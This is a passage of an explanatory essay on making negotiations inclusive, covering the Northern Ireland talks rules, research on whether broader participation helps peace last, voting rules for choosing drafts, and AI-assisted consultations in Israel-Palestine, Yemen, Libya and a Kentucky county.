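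Leaving the Palestinians out did less damage to the Sinai framework, because Egypt and Israel could carry out nearly everything in it themselves. The West Bank framework needed Jordan and the Palestinians to cooperate, and they refused. The comparison isn't a clean test of exclusion, since Begin was also much more attached to the West Bank than to Sinai. But it suggests checking any draft by listing everyone who would have to do something under it and seeing who is missing. In the town, that list includes the church across the street. The plan to move the cross depends on its churchyard, but nobody has asked the congregation.

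### How small parties got into the Northern Ireland talks

By the mid-1990s more than 3,000 people had died in the conflict in Northern Ireland. Unionists, mostly Protestant, wanted Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, mostly Catholic, wanted a united Ireland. The British government held an election on 30 May 1996 to decide who could negotiate. Each of 18 constituencies elected five people, and the ten most successful parties each received two more seats. The parties then chose their negotiators from the 110 people elected, according to a government document published by the Quill Project.

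The extra seats let in four parties that had won no constituency. Two of them, the Progressive Unionist Party and the Ulster Democratic Party, had links to loyalist paramilitaries, armed groups on the unionist side. The Women's Coalition had formed that year after officials refused to make parties put forward gender-balanced lists, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Women parliamentarians of Northern Ireland*. It won 1.0% of the vote, and a Labour coalition won 0.9%, according to Wikipedia's *Northern Ireland Forum*.

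Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), won 15.5% of the vote but could not join the talks while IRA violence continued. It joined in September 1997, after a new ceasefire. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and the smaller UK Unionist Party left that year rather than negotiate with it. Adding people therefore doesn't always make talks more inclusive, because some of those already present may leave.

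With so many parties, a unanimity requirement would have let any one of them block everything. Under the governments' ground rules, reproduced in PA-X's *Ground Rules for Substantive All-Party Negotiations*, departures from unanimity were to stay "within minimal limits". Delegates argued about procedure for more than six weeks, according to The Independent's *Parties' compromise allows discussions to continue*. They settled on the rules in the Quill Project's *Rules of Procedure as Adopted Unanimously 29 July 1996* (1996).

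Under these rules, if the parties could not all agree, the chairman could propose that they go ahead by "sufficient consensus". The rule required the supporting parties to have won a majority of all votes in the 1996 election, to represent a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists, and to make up a majority of the parties taking part (Conciliation Resources, 1999). The British and Irish governments also had to endorse the proposal, except on Northern Ireland's internal government.

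The table uses the election results to show how this would work for two hypothetical proposals, measuring each community's strength by votes. The DUP and the UK Unionists oppose both proposals, and the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP), the largest unionist party, opposes only the second.

| Support for the proposal | UUP in favour | UUP against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all votes | 75% | 51% |
| Share of unionist votes | 57% | 11% |
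| Share of nationalist votes | 100% | 100% |
| Parties | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sufficient consensus? | Yes | No |

The first proposal would pass despite objections from two parties that won 43% of the unionist vote. Most voters and most parties support the second, but it fails because most unionists oppose it.

The UUP had only 46% of the unionist vote, so when the DUP and the UK Unionists opposed it, it needed the PUP or the UDP to make up a majority. Those two parties, which owed their places to the extra seats, could decide whether a proposal passed. The Women's Coalition counted as one party out of ten, the same as the UUP, but it did not affect the unionist and nationalist tests because it represented neither community.

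The talks produced the Good Friday Agreement in April 1998, and 71% of Northern Ireland's voters approved it the next month. The vote gave a say to people who had no party representing them in the talks, but they could only accept or reject the whole text.

### Does peace last longer when more people take part?

In *Anchoring the Peace* (2012), the peace researcher Desirée Nilsson studied 83 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. When an agreement included civil society groups, such as churches, unions and women's organisations, the risk of peace failing was 64% lower. If the chance of peace collapsing in a given year were 10% without these groups, it would be about 4% with them.

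Jana Krause, Werner Krause and Piia Bränfors examined 82 agreements from 42 conflicts in *Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations and the Durability of Peace* (2018). Agreements that women signed tended to last longer. They also contained more provisions for political reform, and the parties carried out more of what they promised. But women signed only 13 of 130 agreements reached between 1990 and 2014, so a few unusual cases could have greatly influenced the result.

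Neither study could assign wars at random to inclusive and exclusive talks. Governments and rebels may be more willing to admit others to the talks once they are tired of fighting, and peace would then be more likely to last regardless of who took part. Statistical adjustments for a war's length or deadliness can't fully account for how willing its leaders are to stop fighting.

Studies of signed agreements also miss the talks that failed. Imagine 100 negotiations between only the government and the rebels, and 100 that include many other groups:

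| | Narrow talks | Inclusive talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiations | 100 | 100 |
| Agreements reached | 60 | 40 |
| Agreements that last | 30 | 28 |
| Share of agreements that last | 50% | 70% |

In this example, inclusive agreements are much more durable, but inclusive talks lead to lasting peace slightly less often because more of them end without an agreement. A researcher who looked only at agreements would see the benefit of inclusion and miss this drawback. In real talks, the drawback may be much smaller or absent. The evidence suggests that exclusion is risky, but a convenor can't assume that inviting a women's group will cut the risk of failure by 64%.

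### Views that disappear from a summary

An AI system could invite a whole town to contribute, because reading another thousand opinions takes little extra computing. The residents would then depend on the system to keep their views in the agreement.

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,000 Americans for their opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 how AI had changed their lives. Each person also said whether their opinion differed from most people's in the country. Language models then summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question, and the researchers scored how well each summary captured each person's view, from 0 to 1.

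Every model's summaries captured the views of people who said they were in the minority less well than other people's. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The best and worst of 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality, so on tariffs, holding a minority view could matter about as much as having the worst model write the summary instead of the best.

People can be wrong about whether their view is unusual. One person who claimed a minority view on tariffs had written that more data was needed, but many others thought the same. So Zhu and colleagues also used software to find opinions whose wording and reasoning were rare among people on the same side or writing about the same theme, such as the argument that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Most models also captured these opinions less well, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs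 and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

The people identified by the two methods overlapped by less than 10%. A town that checked only whether its summary covered both supporters and opponents of the cross would miss the second kind of minority. For example, a resident might want the cross moved because her brother, an atheist, is among the names on it. The summary might count her among the opponents but attribute her position to the separation of church and state.

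These scores came from a program trained on human ratings. They correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48), though better than those of the best general-purpose model (roughly 0.20). A low score also doesn't prove that a minority got less than its share of the summary. If 5% of residents hold a view, a proportional 100-word summary would give it five words, too few to convey much of their reasoning. In the Habermas Machine's small groups, minorities had at least their proportional weight, but this may not hold with 1,000 people.

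Enríquez and colleagues point out that minority views are often underrepresented in the text used to train language models, so the problem could also begin before anyone writes an opinion. A longer summary might help. The residents could also check the summary themselves if the system showed each person the sentence that is supposed to contain their view and let them reply that it doesn't.

### Feeling heard without changing the decision

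A person can take part in a discussion and still have little effect on the outcome. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested AI support for such people with 96 Korean participants. The 24 groups each had three members in senior roles and one in a junior role, and made two business decisions. Some groups had no AI. In others, an AI system posted its own arguments against the position the majority seemed to favor. In the rest, the junior member could also send the system private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

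About 80% of final decisions followed the senior members' preferences, whichever version the group had. But the AI's own counterarguments made junior members feel less marginalised and more satisfied. Interviews suggested that juniors felt less alone in disagreeing with the seniors once the AI was disagreeing too.

Relaying the junior members' messages had the opposite effect. The juniors contributed more, but they felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied. The seniors tended to dismiss the messages because they thought a machine had come up with them, and the juniors had to watch their ideas being ignored. This is a warning about using AI systems in caucuses to pass on ideas without naming their source, as mediators often do. When a human mediator suggests the veterans' idea of a memorial stone without saying whose it is, the other residents may take it seriously because they respect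 her. They may not respect an AI system in the same way, so it can deprive the veterans of credit without making the others more likely to consider their idea.

Lee and Lee's short workshop paper describes an ongoing study and doesn't give the size of these effects. With 24 groups split among three conditions, the results could easily change. The 80% figure is also hard to judge by itself, because three people who agree will usually outvote one, and sometimes they will be right. A better test would give the junior member information that should change the decision, and count how often it did.

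Still, the experiment shows why a town can't use satisfaction to measure influence. Residents who oppose the cross might leave an AI-mediated discussion feeling much better, even if the council then does exactly what it had planned. To detect this, the council could write down its preferred decision before the discussion and publish it afterwards beside the final one.

### Five people and three texts

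The rule for choosing a draft also affects how much the minority counts. Suppose five residents rank three drafts. The majority's draft leaves the cross where it is, the minority's removes it from public view, and the compromise moves it to the churchyard but keeps the names on the lawn.

| Draft | Three residents rank it | Two residents rank it | Lowest rank from anyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
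| Majority text | First | Third | Third |
| Compromise | Second | Second | Second |
| Minority text | Third | First | Third |

In head-to-head votes, the majority text beats each of the others by 3 to 2. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, therefore selects it, even though two of the five residents rank it last. Another rule selects the text whose lowest rank from any resident is highest. Under that rule, the compromise wins because nobody ranks it last.

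The second rule is attractive for a group of five, but it doesn't account for how many people are on each side. If 999 residents preferred the majority text and one preferred the minority text, the rule would still choose the compromise. It is also easy to sabotage. If one of the three majority residents falsely ranks the compromise last, every text has a lowest rank of third, and the rule can't choose among them.

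Rankings also don't show how much less the majority likes the compromise. The three residents might rate the majority text 10 out of 10 and the compromise 9, or they might rate the compromise 1. Their ballots would look the same, but the case for the compromise is much stronger if they rate it only a point lower. Ratings would show the difference, though residents might exaggerate them.

Tessler and colleagues point out that developers could change the counting rule to give minorities a stronger voice. Choosing that rule is a political decision, so the town should make it before anyone knows which draft the rule would favour.

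### Several statements instead of one

A town that wants to know what its residents think can choose several statements instead of a single text. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the population and may contradict one another.

With 1,000 residents and five statements, each statement represents 200 people. To find the statement that would best satisfy some group of 200, the procedure scores each possible statement by the lowest rating among the 200 people who rate it highest. It adds the top-scoring statement to the list, sets those 200 people aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 800, and so on until it has five statements.

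This gives the list a mathematical guarantee. If 200 residents would all rate some possible statement at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, at least one of them will end up with a statement he rates 5 or higher. At the start of the round in which the procedure first sets aside any of these residents, all 200 are still waiting, so it could choose the statement they all like. It chooses the best statement available, so all 200 supporters of the chosen statement must rate it at least 5, including the resident set aside.

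With *n* people and *k* statements, the guarantee covers any group of at least *n*/*k* people who would all like the same statement. For 1,000 residents and five statements, that means at least 200 people, and in a group of exactly 200 it protects only one member. If 300 residents would all rate the same statement 5 or higher, at most 199 of them can end up with a statement they rate below 5, so at least 101 get one they rate 5 or higher. A group of 40 residents has no protection unless the list contains at least 25 statements.

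The guarantee also assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-level scale. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time.

Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 Americans, chosen to match the country in gender and 2020 vote, and generated five statements from the answers. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but called for it to be legal in cases of special hardship. The essay by the six women in Boston gave each side one statement, whereas this list also reflected how many people held each view.

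Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each of the five statements so that the average rating was as high as possible. 84 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one rated it below "well". But a list that GPT-4o wrote from a single request, without the procedure, got 78 such ratings. The procedure's advantage was therefore small, and much of the success seems to have come from offering five statements instead of one.

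The researchers also looked for groups that the list had neglected. The largest group whose members would all have been better served by one of GPT-4o's simpler statements had five people, well short of the 20 needed to break the guarantee. When the researchers instead looked for groups that the simpler statements had neglected in comparison with the list, the largest had nine. The check covered only the ten statements people had rated, so it could have missed a larger group that would have preferred a statement nobody wrote.

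Five statements of very different lengths can still mislead a reader about how many people hold each view. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the method so that a statement needs supporters in proportion to its length. If the town had 1,000 residents and a limit of 200 words, each word would need five supporters, so a 40-word statement would need 200. In their example, nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would include everyone but make the group look evenly split, so their rule gives the nine people's view 90% of the space. They also proved that the guarantee weakens only gradually as the model makes larger mistakes.

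A list like this is a good way to keep minorities in the text, but the town has only one cross and must still decide where to put it. If the council published five statements and then followed the one it had always preferred, the other residents would be in much the same position as the juniors in the Korean experiment.

### Vetoes, dissents and deadlock

A veto is the surest way to give a minority influence over a decision, but it can stop a group from deciding anything. The Good Friday Agreement applied the idea behind sufficient consensus to Northern Ireland's new institutions. Members of the Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other, and some decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists. The largest unionist party and the largest nationalist party lead the government jointly, so either can bring it down by leaving.

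They have done so repeatedly. The British government suspended the institutions in 2002, and Farry's *Northern Ireland* describes governments still trying to restore them in 2006, after the DUP and Sinn Féin had overtaken their more moderate rivals. The institutions returned in 2007, but Northern Ireland again had no working government from 2017 to 2020 and from 2022 to 2024. These three breakdowns lasted more than nine years in total. Formal vetoes didn't cause all of this, and deadlock is much better than the violence that came before. But people from every community still needed hospitals and schools during those years.

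Vetoes for two groups can also leave out everyone else. An Assembly member registered as "other" doesn't count toward either of the required majorities. In the town, vetoes for the veterans' association and the residents who want the cross gone would give none to the congregation that has to look after it, or to people who mostly want the argument to end.

Equal vetoes may also have very unequal effects, because if the two sides don't agree, the cross stays on the lawn, as the veterans' association wants. The town could reduce this advantage by setting a deadline after which an arbitrator approved by both sides would decide, as with a vague clause.

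A recorded dissent lets the majority go ahead, so it doesn't cause deadlock. The minority writes its own objection, and the council has to publish it with the decision. This prevents the council from claiming that everyone agreed, and it gives later residents a reason to reconsider if the objection turns out to be right. But the dissent doesn't change whether the cross stays or goes, so it is a poor substitute for a veto when the decision would seriously or permanently harm the minority.

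Fish and colleagues suggest a check that falls between the two. Participants would rate one another's statements as well as those on the AI system's list. The town would reject the list if a large enough group all rated the same participant's statement highly and rated the statements meant to represent them lower. No one person could block the list, and participants' ratings would override the model's predictions.

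The town could adapt this check for a single agreement. Any 200 of its 1,000 residents who supported the same specific change could send the draft back once, and the mediator would have to revise it or explain publicly why she hadn't. A smaller group could add a signed dissent of up to 100 words. Each of the two main sides could still veto the draft until the deadline, and the church could veto anything involving its churchyard.

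## Where have AI systems worked between real opponents?

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments were strangers who lost nothing if their group failed to agree. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, a group of Israelis and Palestinians tried a related process. The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of peacebuilding organisations, convened the project, and *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes it. Konya works for Remesh, the company whose software hosted the discussions, and a co-author works for ALLMEP, so the account comes from people who helped run the project.

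### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

More than 100 peacebuilders took part, meeting first in separate online dialogues for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. The first group had to begin without reassurance from the others, so the organisers chose the Israeli Jews because they belonged to the more powerful side.

Each group listed its red lines, meaning things it would never do or say and things it would not accept from the other side. The lists were fairly compatible. For example, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had separately ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. Both groups learned this before anyone had to meet the other side.

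One Israeli red line was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When Israeli and Palestinian organisers reviewed this red line, some worried that it would stop people from explaining why the attack had happened. They agreed that calling the attack morally right crossed the line but analysing its causes did not. A vote among the Israelis would not have revealed this ambiguity, because they could all have approved the phrase without discussing what it ruled out.

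About 120 people then joined a dialogue across all three groups. They typed anonymous answers in Hebrew, Arabic or English and voted on a sample of one another's answers. Software predicted the votes they hadn't cast and picked out answers with high support in every group. One wrong prediction about a small group could eliminate a good answer, so the researchers added more answers using a method from Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X. This method looks for support that doesn't depend on which side a voter is on.

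GPT-4 merged the selected answers into short statements and kept the participants' own words where it could. Native speakers corrected the wording, and Israeli and Palestinian reviewers had to accept the set as fair. Everyone then voted on every statement, so the final scores didn't depend on the software's predictions.

A statement's score was its approval in whichever group liked it least, so a large group couldn't outvote a small one.

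| Joint statement | Lowest approval in any group |
| --- | --- |
| **Demands to world leaders** | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 90% |
| An international fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | 93% |
| A place for civil society in peacebuilding talks | 94% |
| An international coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| **Messages to people in the region** | |
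| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Build a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

These are high figures for wartime, but the participants were volunteers who already worked for peace. The settlers and students in the surveys about sacred values, many of whom rejected any trade for peace, would have been a much harder test. Konya and colleagues also don't report how the groups voted on the other topics in the joint dialogue.

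The ten statements don't specify borders, who would govern Jerusalem or what would happen to Palestinian refugees. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that choosing statements by approval alone may favour bland ones, which would make it harder to find terms specific enough for a peace agreement. But some of the statements are specific. All three groups ranked a ceasefire and the release of hostages as their most important demand, both of which would have had immediate consequences.

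The project had no comparison group, so nobody can say whether a human editor's statements would have done as well. GPT-4's clearest contribution was speed. It took a few hours to write a summary that people with different politics can take months to negotiate, which made it practical to run four rounds in one spring and summer. In small blind tests, native speakers consistently preferred the statements GPT-4 wrote when its instructions and examples were in their language rather than English.

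ALLMEP put the five demands into a joint letter to use in its briefings and lobbying. The participants could reject any statement, but the world leaders who received the demands did not have to act on them.

### What the UN used AI for in Yemen and Libya

The United Nations has used the same software since 2020, mainly to hear from people who are not taking part in negotiations. On 8 and 9 June 2020, the office of Martin Griffiths, the UN envoy for Yemen, held three hours of online discussion with more than 500 Yemenis about a ceasefire, the peace process and humanitarian relief. According to the office's own account, *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, no active UN mediation had used the technology before.

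The software let one moderator question hundreds of people at once and see which answers had wide support. Griffiths's team planned to use the answers to inform its own proposals. The software did not write proposals for the warring parties or relay offers between them.

Two participants told the office that they valued anonymity. One of them, Muna Luqman, the founder of a Yemeni aid organisation, also said the questions changed so quickly that she missed most of the open-ended ones. If many others had the same trouble, the mediators mostly learned which ready-made options people preferred. Luqman thought the larger problem was that the peace process was designed for an agreement between two parties and left out other Yemenis, a problem that a consultation could reveal but not fix.

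In January 2021, Stephanie Williams, the acting UN envoy for Libya, held a similar dialogue with 1,000 Libyans. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that 76% wanted national elections that December, 69% wanted a single interim government beforehand, and all of them supported the ceasefire signed the previous October. Unanimity in a country that had just been at war suggests that the sample was unusual or the summary was loosely worded.

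Williams promised to use the answers in the UN-run talks, but the elections did not take place. In June 2026, Libya's rival authorities were still negotiating electoral laws, according to Global Issues' *Libya's political process regains momentum, but window for action is narrowing* (2026). The dialogue gave Williams evidence that most participants wanted to vote, which she could cite to politicians who claimed otherwise, but those politicians still had no new reason to risk losing power.

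The UN has since run more than 60 of these dialogues, but independent evidence about them is scarce. In *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*, Altiok interviewed people who had taken part in Libya and Yemen. His preliminary findings from 2023 were that the dialogues made unequal internet access matter more, created new privacy worries and violated the principle of doing no harm. These findings come from a short summary of work in progress, but they help balance the UN's accounts of its own project.

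### A county plan in Kentucky

Warren County, Kentucky, has about 150,000 people and expects 233,000 by 2050. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, the county government asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time there what they wanted to see over the next 25 years. Participants posted ideas on Pol.is and voted on one another's. An AI tool from Jigsaw, a Google technology incubator, then grouped the ideas by theme and described where people agreed and disagreed, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*.

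Nearly 8,000 people, about 5% of the county's population, contributed 3,940 ideas and more than a million votes. PBS reported the number of participants as about 10% of the residents of Bowling Green, the county's main city.

Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* credits the tool with producing insights "in minutes rather than months". Warren County then took another 13 months to produce its *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). Eight groups of volunteers compared the AI-written report with their own ideas and made recommendations. A consulting firm, guided by a steering committee, combined the recommendations into nine priorities, and the county's governing body received the plan containing them on 30 April 2026.

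At least one popular idea, redeveloping the riverfront, made it through all these stages and into the plan. The county's chief executive told the Bowling Green Daily News that it had more than 80% support (*What Could BG Be?*). However, counting those votes didn't require a language model, and a project that popular might have been included anyway.

Some of the plan's text is also too vague to rule anything out. One priority is to weave "wellness into every area of our lives", which seems unlikely to require any resident to give something up. Other parts are definite, such as a larger convention centre and an indoor sports complex, and people could reasonably object to paying for those. The plan's timeline includes no residents' vote on the nine priorities, so people who disliked the convention centre could object but had no way to reject the text.

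### Young party members in Yemen

The divisions were much deeper in Yemen, where the AI system again worked on a text that people had written. CMI, a Finnish mediation organisation, had helped representatives of Yemen's main political parties write a shared vision of the country in 2040 as a federal democratic republic. Young people had mostly been absent from those talks, although 69% of Yemenis are under 30. *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) describes how CMI, where Kufus is an adviser, asked 150 young party members and independents for their reactions to the vision between January and March 2025.

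A chatbot on WhatsApp sent each person the vision and then asked ten open questions, one at a time. About 60% of the replies were voice messages. Software transcribed and translated them. An AI system sorted the arguments into themes and linked each argument to the words it came from so that staff could check it.

The vision as a whole got favourable reactions from 77% of participants and mostly negative ones from 8.7%. Most of the criticism concerned whether Yemen should remain one country or the south should become independent. The system also found three questions on which participants split almost evenly: whether national reconciliation was possible before a political settlement, whether foreign involvement helped or prolonged the war, and whether democracy or stability should come first.

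The three even splits are probably more useful to a mediator than the 77%. Party officials had nominated the participants, who were therefore likely to approve of a text their own leaders had helped write. Their disagreement is harder to dismiss than their approval, and the parties can use it to see which parts of the vision need more work.

Staff had to correct the system when it confused related terms, such as "federalism" and "decentralisation". This is a serious mistake in Yemen, where a party might agree to give local councils more power but still refuse to create federal states. A summary that treated the two as the same could wrongly report agreement on the issue that divides the country.

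CMI sent the results to the participants and to the party representatives, who were meant to use them when turning the vision into policies. The young people could criticise the vision but not block it, and the parties could ignore their criticism.

Both CMI and Warren County at least planned a way for the results to reach people with power. OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* warns that public consultations often have little effect because they are disconnected from decisions. Faster summaries don't solve that problem, and could make it worse if officials run more consultations than they have time to act on.

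### AI on one side of the table

On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, said at a technology conference in Moscow that one could ask an AI system how to make a negotiated settlement over Ukraine reflect Russia's position more fully and how to argue better for Russia's concerns. He didn't say which models he meant, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026).

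Ukrainian outlets reported that Dmitriev already uses AI to work on peace proposals. The Russian site Life.ru's *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026) presented his remarks as about what Russian models could do, such as drafting an agreement from information the user supplies. He added that people should check the results and make the decisions. His remarks are good evidence of how he thinks a negotiator should use AI, but not of how much of any Russian proposal a model has written.

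This makes the AI system an adviser to one party instead of a drafter for both. That is legitimate, since governments have always employed lawyers to improve a text in their favour, and Ukraine can do the same. But it could change how a single text works. Begin's constant objections at Camp David took him and his advisers many hours. A negotiator with a language model can produce fifty plausible objections to a draft in a morning, which will make it harder for a mediator to tell which ones matter to that party. The mediator could limit each side to its five most important objections in every round.

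### Has an AI system drafted a peace agreement?

None of these cases produced a binding agreement that an AI system had drafted on behalf of two hostile parties. The Israeli and Palestinian statements came closest, because GPT-4 wrote a text for people on both sides and each group could vote it down. But the participants did not represent any government or armed group, and all five demands were for others to act, which is much easier to agree on than what each side would give up itself.

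In Yemen and Libya, the UN used software to learn what the public thought. In CMI's consultation and in Kentucky, AI systems summarised opinions, and people wrote the important text. Dmitriev described a tool for one side. These projects therefore can't show whether using an AI drafter that both sides had accepted would lead an army to withdraw or a government to release prisoners.

### What mediators are being told

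Mediation organisations generally advise their staff to use AI for reading and listening, and to leave the mediating to people. Accord, a publication series from the peacebuilding group Conciliation Resources, predicts that AI will help mediators without replacing them. It suggests using AI to find each party's positions and any common ground in long reports and meeting records. This could have greatly helped the chairmen at the Law of the Sea conference.

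CMI's *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* (2026) recommends combining online tools with in-person meetings, because technology can't replace the trust people build face to face. It warns that people who contribute remotely don't see the trade-offs negotiators must make, and may reject a result they didn't help shape. Mediators should therefore set realistic expectations and show participants how their answers affected the outcome. A pledge to consider people's views, like the one Williams gave in Libya, doesn't meet that standard by itself.

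The guidance also tells mediators to protect people's safety even if fewer of them take part. They should use encryption, allow anonymity and never store data they don't need. This is difficult in practice. CMI's own chatbot in Yemen didn't ask for names, but the system kept the original voice recordings, which can identify people, so that staff could check the transcripts. CMI also warns that anonymity can let people who want to wreck the process take part unnoticed.

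Most of this advice concerns who takes part and whether they are safe. It gives a mediator little help in judging whether a model's draft favours one side. For that, she would need checks such as running the system again with the sides swapped.

The Conflux Center, which works on conflict resolution, and the Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN) offered an online course on AI for mediators in September 2026 and planned an international meeting on the subject for October, according to OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026). The course was for senior and mid-level staff at organisations such as the UN, the African Union and the European Union, as well as for governments, charities and universities. Miloš Strugar, a UN mediation adviser who co-founded the Conflux Center, said resolving conflicts takes "superior human intelligence".
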